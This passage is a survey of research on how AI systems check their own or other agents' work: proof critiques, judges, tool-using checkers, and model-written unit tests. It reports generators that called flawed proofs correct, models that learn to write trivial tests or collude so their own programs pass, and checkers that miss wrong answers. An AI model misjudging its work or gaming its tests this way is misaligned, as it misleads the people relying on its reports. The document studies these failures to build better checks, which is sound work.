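Small error rates add up when a proof must pass all 64 critiques, as they do when any one of several criteria can veto an output. If each critique has a 5% chance of inventing a fault, and the critiques are independent, a correct proof passes all 64 with probability $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%. If the chance is 1%, it passes about 53% of the time. Under the same assumption, repetition is very effective at catching real errors. If each critique has only a 10% chance of finding a real error, the flawed proof passes all 64 about 0.1% of the time. But critiques from one model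 are unlikely to be fully independent, and an error the model can never recognise will pass every time.

In this search, a single model wrote both the proofs and the critiques, and mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 critiques. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

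Before it was trained to assess its own work, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made it write an assessment after each proof, and based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. A wrong proof can still earn 0.24 if the assessment describes its faults accurately, but it earns nothing if the assessment calls it perfect.

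The two models also label new training data. One writes several critiques of a proof, and the other, the meta-verifier, checks each reported fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a score of 1. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or discarded. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give a figure.

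### Training only the verdict

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler kind of training, in which the model judges whether one of its own answers to a mathematics problem is correct. The reward depends only on whether the verdict matches a reference answer. Half the answers in each batch are correct and half are wrong, so calling every answer correct earns no more reward than guessing.

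The experiments used three small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Models trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 21.7% after training to judge and 20.2% after training to solve for the 1.5-billion model, 29.5% and 28.5% for the 3-billion model, and 38.4% and 38.9% for the 7-billion model. The judge-trained 7-billion model also used about a quarter as much text per solution as the solve-trained one. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best accuracy at two of the three sizes, including 40.3% for the 7-billion model.

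Chen and colleagues also asked each model to judge solutions written by a different model.

| Share of verdicts that were right (%) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.6 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| Trained to solve | 46.0 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| Trained to judge | 62.3 | 65.7 | 69.5 |

The paper concludes that when a model gets better at solving problems, it doesn't get correspondingly better at checking solutions. The results for the two smaller models support this. But training the largest of the three to solve problems improved its verdicts almost as much as training it to judge solutions, and the study didn't test anything larger. Even after being trained to judge, the largest model was wrong in about 30% of its verdicts.

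*Critique-Coder* (2025) found a different pattern in programming. Critique training alone did worse than ordinary training, but mixing the two raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a coding benchmark by 2.4 points over ordinary training alone. The effect of critique training may therefore depend on the task or the training setup.

A model trained this way is a judge rather than a critic, because its reward depends only on the verdict. If it rejects an answer for a bad reason, its training gave it no incentive to state a reason that someone else could check.

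### Giving the checker tools

In the CTRL experiments, an untrained critic given test results did as well as the trained critic without them, and it broke no correct programs. The test results alone, without a critique, raised the success rate to only 8.97%.

Some tasks need evidence other than test results. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) gives a checker a Python interpreter, a symbolic solver and a search engine. The checker works out the answer with whichever tools suit the question and compares its result with the candidate answer. With GPT-4o as the checker, 85% of its verdicts on a set of competition mathematics problems were right, compared with 75% for the same model with a plain checking prompt. The improvement was 5 percentage points on questions that combine facts from several sources and only 1 point on one set of logic puzzles.

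Requiring evidence can also make a critic less likely to invent faults. *CriticAL* (2024) has a language model critique statistical models and express each suspected fault as a summary statistic. In one demonstration, the statistical model lacked a variable for the floor of a building. Without the summary statistic requirement, the language model invented problems and added irrelevant variables such as county and soil.

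### What disappears when files become text

Many agents now produce spreadsheets, presentations and calendar entries. A language model can't read these in their original form without tools, so developers often convert them to text before a model checks them. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies how the conversion affects the check.

Consider the criterion "the total in the spreadsheet is computed, not typed in". Three cells contain 120, 80 and 50, and the cell below them shows the total. In one version of the file, that cell contains the formula `=SUM(B2:B4)`. In the other, the generator typed the number 250. A text export that keeps only the displayed values gives the same result for both:

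| Cell | Exported text | File with a formula | File with a typed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| B3 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B4 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B5 | 250 | `=SUM(B2:B4)` | 250 |

A judge reading the export can confirm that 250 is the right total, but it can't determine from the text which file it has, and neither could a more capable model. If the judge has to answer yes or no, it will accept both files or reject both, unless its answer varies by chance.

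A checker that can open the file only has to read cell B5. A formula can still include a typed-in number, as in `=SUM(B2:B3)+50`, so the checker can also change B4 from 50 to 60 in a copy of the file and recalculate. The total should change to 260. If it stays at 250, it doesn't depend on B4.

A judge that can't see a formula directly can sometimes rely on a log of the generator's actions. The log must include the command that wrote the formula, and the judge must check that no later command replaced the formula with a number.

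Dücker and colleagues collected 24 tasks in which an agent did the work of a junior investment banker, such as building a valuation model in a spreadsheet. Experts had written a rubric for each task, with 2,464 yes-or-no criteria in total. Two bankers judged every criterion by opening the original files. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels.

A language model then described what a checker would have to do to judge each criterion, and grouped the descriptions into nine capabilities.

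| What the checker has to do | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure from its inputs | 522 |
| Inspect fonts, colours, layout and branding | 406 |
| Compare a stated value with the brief or source data | 399 |
| Confirm that required sections, files and columns exist | 322 |
| Trace a value from one sheet or file to another | 227 |
| Check titles, tab names and other labels | 223 |
| Check disclosures, and whether claims fit the analysis | 129 |
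| Check dates and the order of periods | 123 |
| Check signs and totals against accounting conventions | 113 |

According to Dücker and colleagues, six of the nine involve properties such as formulas, layout settings and references between files, which conversion to text or images can destroy.

### A checker that works in the same environment

The study draws three design principles from these capabilities. The checker should choose which files to open and which tools to use for each criterion, because the criterion's wording doesn't determine the steps. It should run in the same environment as the agent, with the same files and software, but be unable to change the agent's work. It should also accept written guidance on conventions that experts take for granted, such as whether costs appear as negative numbers.

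Dücker and colleagues built a checker called Gandalf on these principles. It runs on a temporary copy of the files after the agent has finished. They compared it with three existing systems, using the same language model (Gemini 3 Flash) in each. They also used a second set of 396 criteria from personal tasks, such as managing a calendar and sending messages.

| Checker | Evidence it uses | Errors, banking (%) | Errors, personal tasks (%) | Cost, banking |
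|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Original files and tools | 9.2 | 5.3 | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3 | 21.8 | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | Log of the agent's actions | 11.1 | 7.6 | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, read in a planned sequence of steps | 18.5 | 19.8 | $53.25 |

On the banking tasks, extracted text was nearly as good as the original files. Many of the criteria for these tasks specify a value that should appear, and converting a file to text preserves the values it displays. On the personal tasks, the checker using extracted text made about four times as many errors as Gandalf. The criteria for these tasks are often about whether an agent sent a message or created an event, which a snapshot of files may not show. The action log records such events, and the checker that relied on it did nearly as well as Gandalf without opening any files.

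Gandalf costs less on the banking tasks partly because it judges about half of a rubric's criteria in one session. Archipelago and AutoRubric make a separate model call for each criterion and resend much of the same material each time.

Direct access didn't help when a criterion required tracing a value between sheets or files. Gandalf was wrong on these criteria 15.4% of the time, slightly more often than the checkers using extracted text (14.5%) and the action log (14.1%).

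These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of access. Dücker and colleagues tested Gandalf without its specialised data tools and without its written guidance. Neither change had a clear effect on accuracy, but in both cases the checker could still open all the files, and the agent had already copied much of the data it retrieved into them. The guidance made the checker stricter, so it found more unmet criteria but also wrongly rejected more that the agent had met.

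Changing the language model inside Gandalf had a much larger effect on the balance between the two errors. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf accepted about 14% of the criteria that the bankers had marked as unmet and rejected about 7% of those they had marked as met. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it accepted only about 3% of the unmet criteria but rejected about 16% of the met ones. The study's main accuracy measure, F1, combines the share of unmet criteria that the checker rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. F1 was 0.864 with Gemini and 0.849 with GPT-6.1-Sol, a difference small enough to be due to chance, even though Gandalf accepted only about a fifth as many unmet criteria with GPT-6.1-Sol.

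## Checking a research answer by looking up its weak points

A checker can open a spreadsheet that an agent has produced, but the evidence for a research answer is scattered across the web, so the checker first has to decide what to look up. DeepVerifier, from Wan and colleagues, looks up only the points where an answer seems most likely to be wrong instead of repeating the entire search.

DeepVerifier checks the work of deep research agents, which plan a search, open pages and files, and run code before they answer. Most of the experiments used Cognitive Kernel-Pro, an open-source agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same model ran the check.

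### One answer from start to finish

Wan and colleagues don't show how their system handles the earliest-publication question step by step, so the details of the example below are invented, but its steps follow the model's instructions as printed in the paper.

**Summarising the agent's steps.** The full record of an agent's work is too long for a model to read at once. In one set of 90 runs it averaged 8.2 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest record had 60 million. A model therefore lists, for each step, the sources that the agent visited and the information it took from each. For the 2009 answer, the summary might be:

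- Step 1: a web search for the researcher's name, which led to a university profile page.
- Step 2: the profile page, which lists twelve papers under the heading "Selected publications", the oldest from 2009.

The summary is meant to describe the steps without interpreting them. The later stages work from it instead of the full record, so a careless summary can hide the mistake. If it shortened the heading to "Publications", the next stage would have less evidence that the list was incomplete.

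**Matching behaviour to known failures.** The model then reads the summary and a list of ways research agents go wrong. It pairs each suspicious behaviour with one entry on the list, or reports no potential errors. Here it might pair "treated the oldest paper on a selective list as the first paper" with an entry for premature conclusions.

**Writing the questions.** Next, the model proposes the fewest lookups, at most three, that would settle whether the answer is correct. Each lookup consists of a source and a yes-or-no question about it. The last column of the table shows what the next stage finds.

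| Source | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A catalogue of conference papers | Does it list a paper by this researcher from before 2009? | Yes, one from 2003 |
| The researcher's own CV | Does it list a paper from before 2009? | Yes, the same one |
| The profile page | Does it present its list as complete? | No |

None of these questions asks for the researcher's earliest publication, because answering that would mean doing the original task again.

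A second copy of the research agent looks up the answers to the questions one at a time. Its instructions contain only the source and the question, so it can't copy the first agent's reasoning.

**Scoring.** A judge model receives the task, the answer, the summary and the findings. It writes a short explanation and then gives a score: 1 for completely incorrect, 2 for mostly incorrect, 3 for mostly correct or 4 for completely correct. An answer that scores 3 or 4 is accepted. Two sources list a 2003 paper, so the 2009 answer should score 1.

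The paper also includes a rubric for grading the agent's work from "poor" to "excellent" on five aspects, such as its sources and reasoning. The judge's printed instructions don't mention this rubric, so it is unclear how the grades affect the score.

After the judge rejects an answer, a model writes a brief reflection and up to three instructions for another attempt. It could tell the agent to sort the catalogue's full list by year, to confirm that the author of the 2003 paper is the same person, and to avoid selective lists. If the lookups have already revealed an answer, the model may suggest it too. The agent then tries again, and DeepVerifier checks the new answer from the beginning. The loop ends when the judge accepts an answer or the agent reaches the retry limit.

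A badly chosen question would not have caught the mistake. "Is the oldest paper on the profile page from 2009?" names a source and has a yes-or-no answer, but the answer is yes, which seems to support the wrong year. The method works only if the model checks the part of the answer that is actually wrong, and the list of known failures is meant to help it find that part.

### Where the failure list came from

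To build the list, Wan and colleagues ran the agent on 90 tasks from WebAggregatorQA, a set of questions that require information from several websites. The agent took between 2 and 156 steps per task, with an average of 33, and got slightly more than half of the answers wrong.

For each wrong answer, two research staff compared the agent's steps with a human solution from the dataset. They recorded every point where the agent went wrong, such as missing a key piece of evidence or misreading an instruction. Their combined notes contained 555 such points, or about 12 per wrong answer.

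Two annotators with experience in AI research grouped an initial 50 error points into categories, then revised the categories over several rounds. The final list has five classes and thirteen subclasses. The table gives examples of errors in each class.

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Finding sources | The agent uses the wrong evidence or relies on generic searches |
| Reasoning | It concludes too early, misinterprets evidence or makes unsupported claims |
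| Understanding the problem | It misreads the task or drifts away from the goal |
| Actions | It uses the wrong tool, makes a formatting error or fails to operate a web page |
| Reaching the step limit | It runs out of steps, often because of an early mistake |

Problems with finding sources were the most common, followed by reasoning errors.

According to the paper's description of its method, people identified the errors in this list, with correct solutions to refer to, and sorted the errors into categories. Yet the abstract still describes the list as "automatically constructed" in the version that Wan and colleagues published in July 2026.

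The questions about each new answer are self-generated, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes them about its own work. The failure list makes the check more independent by giving the model outside knowledge about where its earlier answers went wrong. Wan and colleagues didn't test DeepVerifier with only the list removed, so it isn't clear how much this knowledge contributes.

Two people recorded the errors, and on average 63% of the error points from one matched points from the other. The paper calls this relatively high agreement, but more than a third of one person's points were still missing from the other's notes. The merged list kept all the points from both. A missing entry is more serious than an unnecessary one, because the model has to match each suspicion to something on the list. An unnecessary entry does limited harm, since it can only prompt a question and the lookup supplies the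 evidence.

The annotators also examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so their list doesn't show how often agents do the same things and still answer correctly. If relying on a generic search is common in successful runs too, it is a poor sign of error, and treating it as one could lead the checker to mark correct answers as suspect.

### What the lookups and the narrow questions add

Wan and colleagues tested the main parts of DeepVerifier with an ablation, which removes one part of a system at a time. The answers being checked were to questions from GAIA-Web, the subset of GAIA that requires web browsing.

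In the version without lookups, a model judged each answer without gathering new evidence. In the version without decomposition, an agent with web access judged each answer as a whole, without breaking the check into narrow questions. All three versions used the same model.

In the paper, precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the checker rejected. F1 combines the two.

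| Version | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 75.0 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 |
| Without lookups | 100.0 | 14.3 | 60.0 | 25.0 |
| Without decomposition | 87.0 | 47.6 | 72.2 | 61.5 |

The paper doesn't give the number of answers behind these percentages, but they all fit a set of 90 answers, 42 wrong and 48 correct. For example, a version that rejected 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, would have a precision of 75% and a recall of 71.4% (30 of 42). The same arithmetic gives the counts for the other versions.

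| Version | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Correct answers rejected (of 48) | Answers accepted | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 | 50 | 76% |
| Without lookups | 6 | 0 | 84 | 57% |
| Without decomposition | 20 | 3 | 67 | 67% |

DeepVerifier accepted 38 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so its accepted accuracy was 76%. Without any check, a user would have received all 90 answers, of which 53% were correct.

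The judge without lookups hardly improved on that. It never rejected a correct answer, so its precision was perfect, but it accepted 36 of the 42 wrong ones. According to Wan and colleagues, it caught obvious problems, such as a run that had not executed properly, but missed answers that relied on secondary sources or invented facts. Web access alone raised the number of wrong answers caught from 6 to 20, and the narrow questions raised it to 30.

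With its narrow questions, DeepVerifier caught ten more wrong answers than the agent that judged each answer as a whole, but it also rejected seven more correct ones. Overall, it judged 68 of the 90 answers correctly, compared with 65 for the simpler agent. With so few answers, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

DeepVerifier may therefore be partly stricter and only partly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Comparing the versions at several pass marks would help separate these effects, but the paper reports only one set of results for each version. For example, if the agent without decomposition accepted only answers it gave full marks, it might catch more wrong answers and reject more correct ones, as DeepVerifier does.

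The abstract says that DeepVerifier improves F1 by "12%-48%", but these figures are percentage points. Its F1 of 73.2 is 11.6 points above the version without decomposition and 48.2 points above the version without lookups. As relative increases, the gains are about 19% and 193%.

The paper is also unclear about which runs it used for this ablation. It says the answers came from GAIA-Web, but refers to a table that describes the 90 WebAggregatorQA runs used to build the failure list. Testing the list on those same runs would have given it an unfair advantage. The reference is probably a mistake, because the table gives 0.96 correct answers for every wrong one, whereas the ablation's percentages imply 1.14.

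### Retrying after a rejection

Wan and colleagues also measured the effect of having DeepVerifier send rejected answers back to the agent with feedback. They preferred this to choosing among several independent attempts because an agent often repeats the same mistake across attempts, while feedback can prompt it to search differently.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly before any feedback, in the best round reported, and after ten rounds. XBench-DeepSearch is a Chinese benchmark of search and tool use. The fine-tuned model is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that the team trained for this purpose.

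| Questions | Model | No feedback | Best round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, all questions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.2 | 60.1 | 58.9 |
| GAIA, web questions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.1 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| GAIA, other questions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6 | 56.2 | 54.9 |
| GAIA, all questions | GPT-4.1 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| GAIA, all questions | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
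| XBench-DeepSearch | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| BrowseComp | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

Most of the improvement on GAIA came from the web questions, where the number of correct answers rose from 46 out of 90 to 56 after ten rounds. On the other questions, which involve files and reasoning, accuracy rose by just over one percentage point. This difference would be expected, because the method looks for claims that a source can confirm or refute.

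The abstract claims accuracy gains of 8% to 11% on difficult parts of GAIA and on XBench. The GAIA results with Claude support this, since the best gain on the full set was 7.9 points and the final gain on the web questions was 11.1. On XBench, though, the gain was 6 points in the best round and 3 after ten rounds.

The gain also varied with the model. GPT-4.1 finished only 2.4 points above its starting score on GAIA, compared with 6.7 for Claude.

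These experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the check itself. An agent that gets up to ten more attempts has more chances to find the answer, even without advice. The feedback can also contain the answer, which means DeepVerifier has solved the problem for the agent. A comparison with an agent that started again without feedback after each rejection would have separated these effects.

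### Why more rounds stop helping

With Claude on GAIA, accuracy was highest in the fourth round and then fell slightly. Wan and colleagues attribute this to revision fixing some wrong answers but breaking some correct ones. Fixes were more common at first but declined quickly, while the rarer new errors continued from round to round. Both effects also appeared in the CTRL experiments.

Judging by the ablation counts, DeepVerifier would accept 50 of the 90 answers after a single check, including 12 that were wrong. It would stop working on accepted answers, so those 12 would stay wrong. Even if the agent got every other question right, the final accuracy would be 78 out of 90, or 87%.

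The other 40 answers would go back to the agent, 30 of them wrong and 10 correct. The agent is likely to fix the easiest of the wrong answers in the first few rounds. As those leave the loop, more of the remaining questions are ones that the agent can't solve or whose correct answers the judge keeps rejecting.

The wording of the feedback instructions makes a mistaken rejection harder to undo. They describe the rejected answer as "a wrong answer given by an agent" and tell the model writing the feedback to help reach the correct one. They don't tell it to check whether the rejection was justified.

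Suppose 2009 had been the right year, and the 2003 paper in the catalogue was by someone else with the same name. DeepVerifier would reject the correct answer and send the agent to look for earlier work, and might even suggest the 2003 paper. The agent could then return that paper. If the next check used the same catalogue without comparing the two authors, it would probably accept the wrong answer.

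The decline after the peak was small. On GAIA's web questions, Claude had 57 correct answers in the fourth round, 55 in the eighth and 56 in the tenth. The improvement had clearly stopped, but these numbers don't show that accuracy had started to fall. The XBench scores were more erratic, going from 42% after the first round to 47% after the second and 41% after the third, so the best score may have been partly luck.

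A user couldn't have picked the best round in advance, because Wan and colleagues identified it by comparing every round's answers with the correct ones, which a user doesn't have. The score after a fixed number of rounds is a better guide to what a user would get. On XBench, the average over the ten rounds was 43.6%, 2.6 points above the starting score.

### Training a small model on good checks

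Open models that haven't been trained to use feedback gain little from a retry loop. Qwen3-8B barely improved in these experiments, so Wan and colleagues turned successful checks into training examples.

DeepVerifier-4K is a publicly released set of 4,646 training examples. To build it, researchers collected 400 answers to WebAggregatorQA questions and had DeepVerifier check them using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They kept only the checks that had accepted a correct answer or rejected a wrong one, balanced the two kinds, and split them into individual prompts and responses. Although a model wrote the text, the data also contains outside knowledge because the filtering used known answers.

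The team then trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of DeepVerifier-4K and an existing set of research-agent examples. With ten rounds of feedback, the resulting model, DeepVerifier-8B, gained 5.5 points on GAIA, rising from 26.7% to 32.2%. A model trained only on the existing examples gained 2.6 points. The checking examples seem to have roughly doubled the benefit of feedback, and they brought the small model level with GPT-4.1, which finished at 31.9%.

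Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, used in these experiments, both date from the first half of 2025, and the best round on BrowseComp reached only 10%. *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 74.9% for the newer Kimi-K2.5 with tools. The failure list describes the mistakes of a much weaker agent, so a current agent may need a different list.

### Separating the check from a fresh start

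Marco DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba's international commerce division, also checks its own answers. It runs on a model trained from Qwen3-8B. Zhu and colleagues cite DeepVerifier as evidence that checking the answer to a search question can be fairly reliable even when finding it is hard.

Whenever Marco proposes an answer, the system applies some fixed rules to it and has the same model judge it. If the agent has time left, it can keep searching and propose other answers. At the end, it compares all its candidates and produces a final answer. DeepVerifier instead stops at the first answer it accepts.

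When a search is going badly, Marco can also delete everything except its basic instructions and the original question, then start again. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of these restarts separately from the effect of checking, which Wan and colleagues hadn't done. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly. BrowseComp-ZH is the Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp.

| Method | GAIA (text only) | XBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp (200 questions) | BrowseComp-ZH |
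|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61.2 | 75.0 | 17.3 | 29.3 |
| Restarts | 61.5 | 72.0 | 23.7 | 38.9 |
| Restarts and checking | 69.9 | 82.0 | 32.3 | 47.1 |

Restarts alone produced 6.4 of the 15.0 points of improvement on the English BrowseComp questions and 9.6 of the 17.8 on the Chinese ones. They made almost no difference on GAIA, and on XBench the score fell by 3 points. Checking then added 8.2 to 10.0 points on each of the four sets.

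This is better evidence for checking than DeepVerifier's retry results, but switching on checking also lets the agent collect several candidates before it chooses an answer. Zhu and colleagues don't compare the results with a majority vote over the same candidates, so the verdicts themselves may account for less than the full 8 to 10 points.

They also used checks to prepare Marco's training data. Automatically written search questions often have more than one valid answer because the clues are too vague. To prevent this, one model wrote two or three clues about a chosen answer, and another searched for a different answer that fitted them all. If it found one, a third model added a clue to rule it out, and the search began again, for up to ten rounds.

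Training on questions screened this way, rather than on the same number of unscreened questions, raised the GAIA score from 55.3% to 57.6% and the BrowseComp-ZH score from 24.5% to 26.8%. It made no clear difference on the English BrowseComp, where the score went from 14.2% to 13.8%.

Zhu and colleagues then added example runs in which a separate agent had checked both the intermediate results and the final answer. This raised the GAIA score by another 5.2 points but the BrowseComp-ZH score by only 0.2. On the hardest searches, learning from examples of checking therefore helped much less than checking each new answer did.

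### Finding an error and fixing it

A retry loop needs a checker that can find errors and an agent that can correct them. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measures these two abilities separately in ten agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The agents almost always checked their work before finishing. On average, they detected 61% of their wrong results and accepted 90% of their correct ones.

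DeepVerifier detected 71% of wrong answers and passed 79% of correct ones in its ablation. The terminal agents' checks caught a smaller share of wrong results and passed a larger share of correct ones, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. When one of these agents reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but when it found none, the result was correct only about 52% of the time, partly because most of the results being checked were wrong.

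Even after correctly detecting an error, the agents repaired it in only 49% of cases on average. Repair rates varied much more than detection rates, ranging from 24% for the weakest agent to 76% for the strongest, compared with 49% to 72% for detection. For the weakest agents, a better checker would mostly lead to more rejected answers that they couldn't fix.

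## Checking a program with tests the model wrote itself

Judging a program by its output requires knowing what the output should be. A unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. Many programming requests come without tests, so developers have built systems in which the model writes its own.

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of whole numbers, or `None` if there isn't one. For the list [5, 5, 3], the answer is 3. A model writing tests for this function might pair [4, 4, 1] with 4, although the correct answer is 1. That test rejects correct programs and accepts programs that count duplicates separately, since those return 4 too. Other tests are correct but don't help to choose between candidate programs. For example, a test that pairs [1, 2, 3] with 2 would pass almost any attempt at the function.

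These faults may help explain why selecting patches with model-written tests gave worse results than selecting them with rubrics in the Agentic Rubrics experiments. The faults are hard to find because the obvious way to check a test is to run it on a correct program, and no candidate program has yet been shown to be correct.

### Agreement between programs and tests

In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had a model write many programs and many tests for the same problem, then used each set to judge the other. They ran every program on every test and recorded the results in an execution matrix, a table with a row for each program and a column for each test. An entry is 1 if the program passes the test and 0 if it fails. A program's pass count is the number of tests it passes, and a test's pass count is the number of programs that pass it.

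The simplest rule is to choose the program that passes the most tests. CodeT instead groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. In one example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, and another program passes four. The simplest rule would choose the program that passes four. CodeT scores the pair 2 × 3 = 6 and the single program 1 × 4 = 4, so it chooses one of the pair.

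CodeT assumes that wrong programs are usually wrong in different ways, so a large group is unlikely to form around a mistake. With 100 programs per problem from code-davinci-002, it raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping programs by their outputs without using the tests' expected outputs reached 55.1%, so the model's expected outputs helped even though nobody had checked them. At least one of the 100 programs was correct on 92.1% of the problems, which means CodeT missed an available correct program on about a quarter of all problems. On CodeContests, where the problems are much harder, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

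The same agreement can also be used to judge the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) runs generated tests against generated programs and discards those that this comparison marks as invalid tests.

### Training a model to write better tests

CodeT uses a model without further training. CURE, introduced in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), trains one model to write both programs and tests. It relies on tests often being easier to write than programs, because working out the answer for one small input may not require a general algorithm.

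During training, CURE has a few trusted tests for each problem but no trusted program. It treats a program as correct if it passes all the trusted tests, then rewards each generated test as follows:

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail the test} & \text{if every correct program passes it} \\ -(\text{number of wrong programs that pass the test}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

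Suppose two of five programs are correct. A test that both correct programs pass and two of the wrong ones fail earns 2. A test that all five pass earns 0, and a test that one correct program fails and two wrong ones pass earns −2. Wang and colleagues warn that a simpler reward, based only on whether correct programs pass, would encourage trivial tests. They report that training Qwen2.5 models with CURE improved the accuracy of individual programs by 5.3% and that of programs selected with generated tests by 9.0%.

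Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, also used no trusted tests. Their method, Sol-Ver, has the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 write about 100,000 problems, then write programs and tests for them. If a program passes all the generated tests for its problem, Sol-Ver treats both as correct and trains the model on them. Programs that fail those tests become examples of what to avoid. In the first of three rounds, the model produced a program that passed all its tests for only 45% of the problems.

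Before this training, using the model's own tests to choose among several programs lowered accuracy on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, from 38.6% to 35.0%. The expected outputs in these tests were often wrong. For example, one function had to convert seconds to whole minutes, and in the first round of training the model wrote a test with 3 as the expected output for 3,781 seconds. The expected output was 61 after the second round and 63, the correct answer, after the third.

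| After three rounds of Sol-Ver | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that were correct (%) | 38.6 → 41.0 | 18.2 → 27.2 |
| Expected outputs that were correct (%) | 42.7 → 51.8 | 20.1 → 41.5 |
| Wrong programs that passed the tests (%) | 12.8 → 9.6 | 20.8 → 18.6 |

On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, the model became twice as likely to predict the right output, but almost as many wrong programs passed its tests as before. A test can have the right expected output and still be too easy to catch a wrong program. Sol-Ver already guards against one form of this problem by choosing tests with varied expected outputs, because a function that always returns `True` would pass any set of tests that all expect `True`.

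*Code-A1* deals with easy tests by using two models with opposing goals. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, argue that a single model rewarded for both tasks can learn to write tests that its own programs will pass, which they call self-collusion. Earlier systems avoided this by hiding the program from the model while it wrote the tests, but the tests were then too general to catch mistakes in a particular program. In Code-A1, a separate test writer reads the program and earns more when the program fails. If *V* is the share of its tests that are valid and *P* is the share of valid tests that the program passes, the reward starts out as

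$$R_{\text{test}} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)(1-P).$$

The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5. At that setting, five valid tests earn 0.5 if the program passes them all and 0.7 if it fails two. With $\alpha = 1$, only validity counted, and the test writer ended up writing trivial tests. With $\alpha = 0$, training became unstable.

The system also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. The programmer has to pass these as well as the new tests, and the test writer's reward begins to depend on whether its new tests are harder than the old ones. One task was to find every set of three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A program passed all the human-written tests but mishandled repeated answers. The trained test writer exposed the error with lists such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

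Code-A1's largest models, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 70.72% on three programming benchmarks, only slightly above the 70.37% from training on human-written tests and the 70.39% from training a single model for both tasks. The lead over single-model training was larger for the smaller models, at about 1.1 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.5 points with 3 billion. Code-A1 also needs a correct program for every training problem, which it uses to check each test and replace wrong expected outputs. Separating the two models prevents collusion, but the correct programs are needed to stop the test writer from earning a reward for wrong tests.

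### How CoSPlay works

CoSPlay, from Hu and colleagues, needs no training and no trusted tests. While solving each new problem, it tries to improve both the programs and the tests.

The model first writes short hints about possible solutions, then expands single hints and pairs of hints into plans. For each plan, it lists likely mistakes and overlooked cases. For example, a plan to sort the list and take the second-last value should lead to a test with duplicates.

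The model then writes 16 programs from these plans, and the system assembles 16 tests. Half of the test inputs come from the list of likely mistakes, and the other half are random valid inputs. To find the expected output, the model solves each input four times, and the system keeps the test only if at least three answers agree. This removes many wrong tests, but it can also remove the most useful ones, because the inputs most likely to expose a mistake are often the hardest to solve. The random inputs help make up for the useful tests lost this way.

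*DuET* (2026) instead has the model write both code and pseudocode to predict a test's expected output. The computer runs the code on the test input, the model works through the pseudocode itself, and a weighted vote picks the output. With either method, the vote can pick a wrong output if the model makes the same mistake consistently.

CoSPlay next runs every program on every test and begins a series of repairs.

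| Step | What CoSPlay looks for | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programs that pass no tests | Replaces them with new programs |
| 2 | The test with the lowest pass count above zero | Has the model rewrite it, after seeing the programs that passed |
| 3 | The test with the highest pass count that at least one program fails | Has the model repair every program that fails it |
| 4 | Tests that every program passes, or that none passes | Replaces them with new tests |

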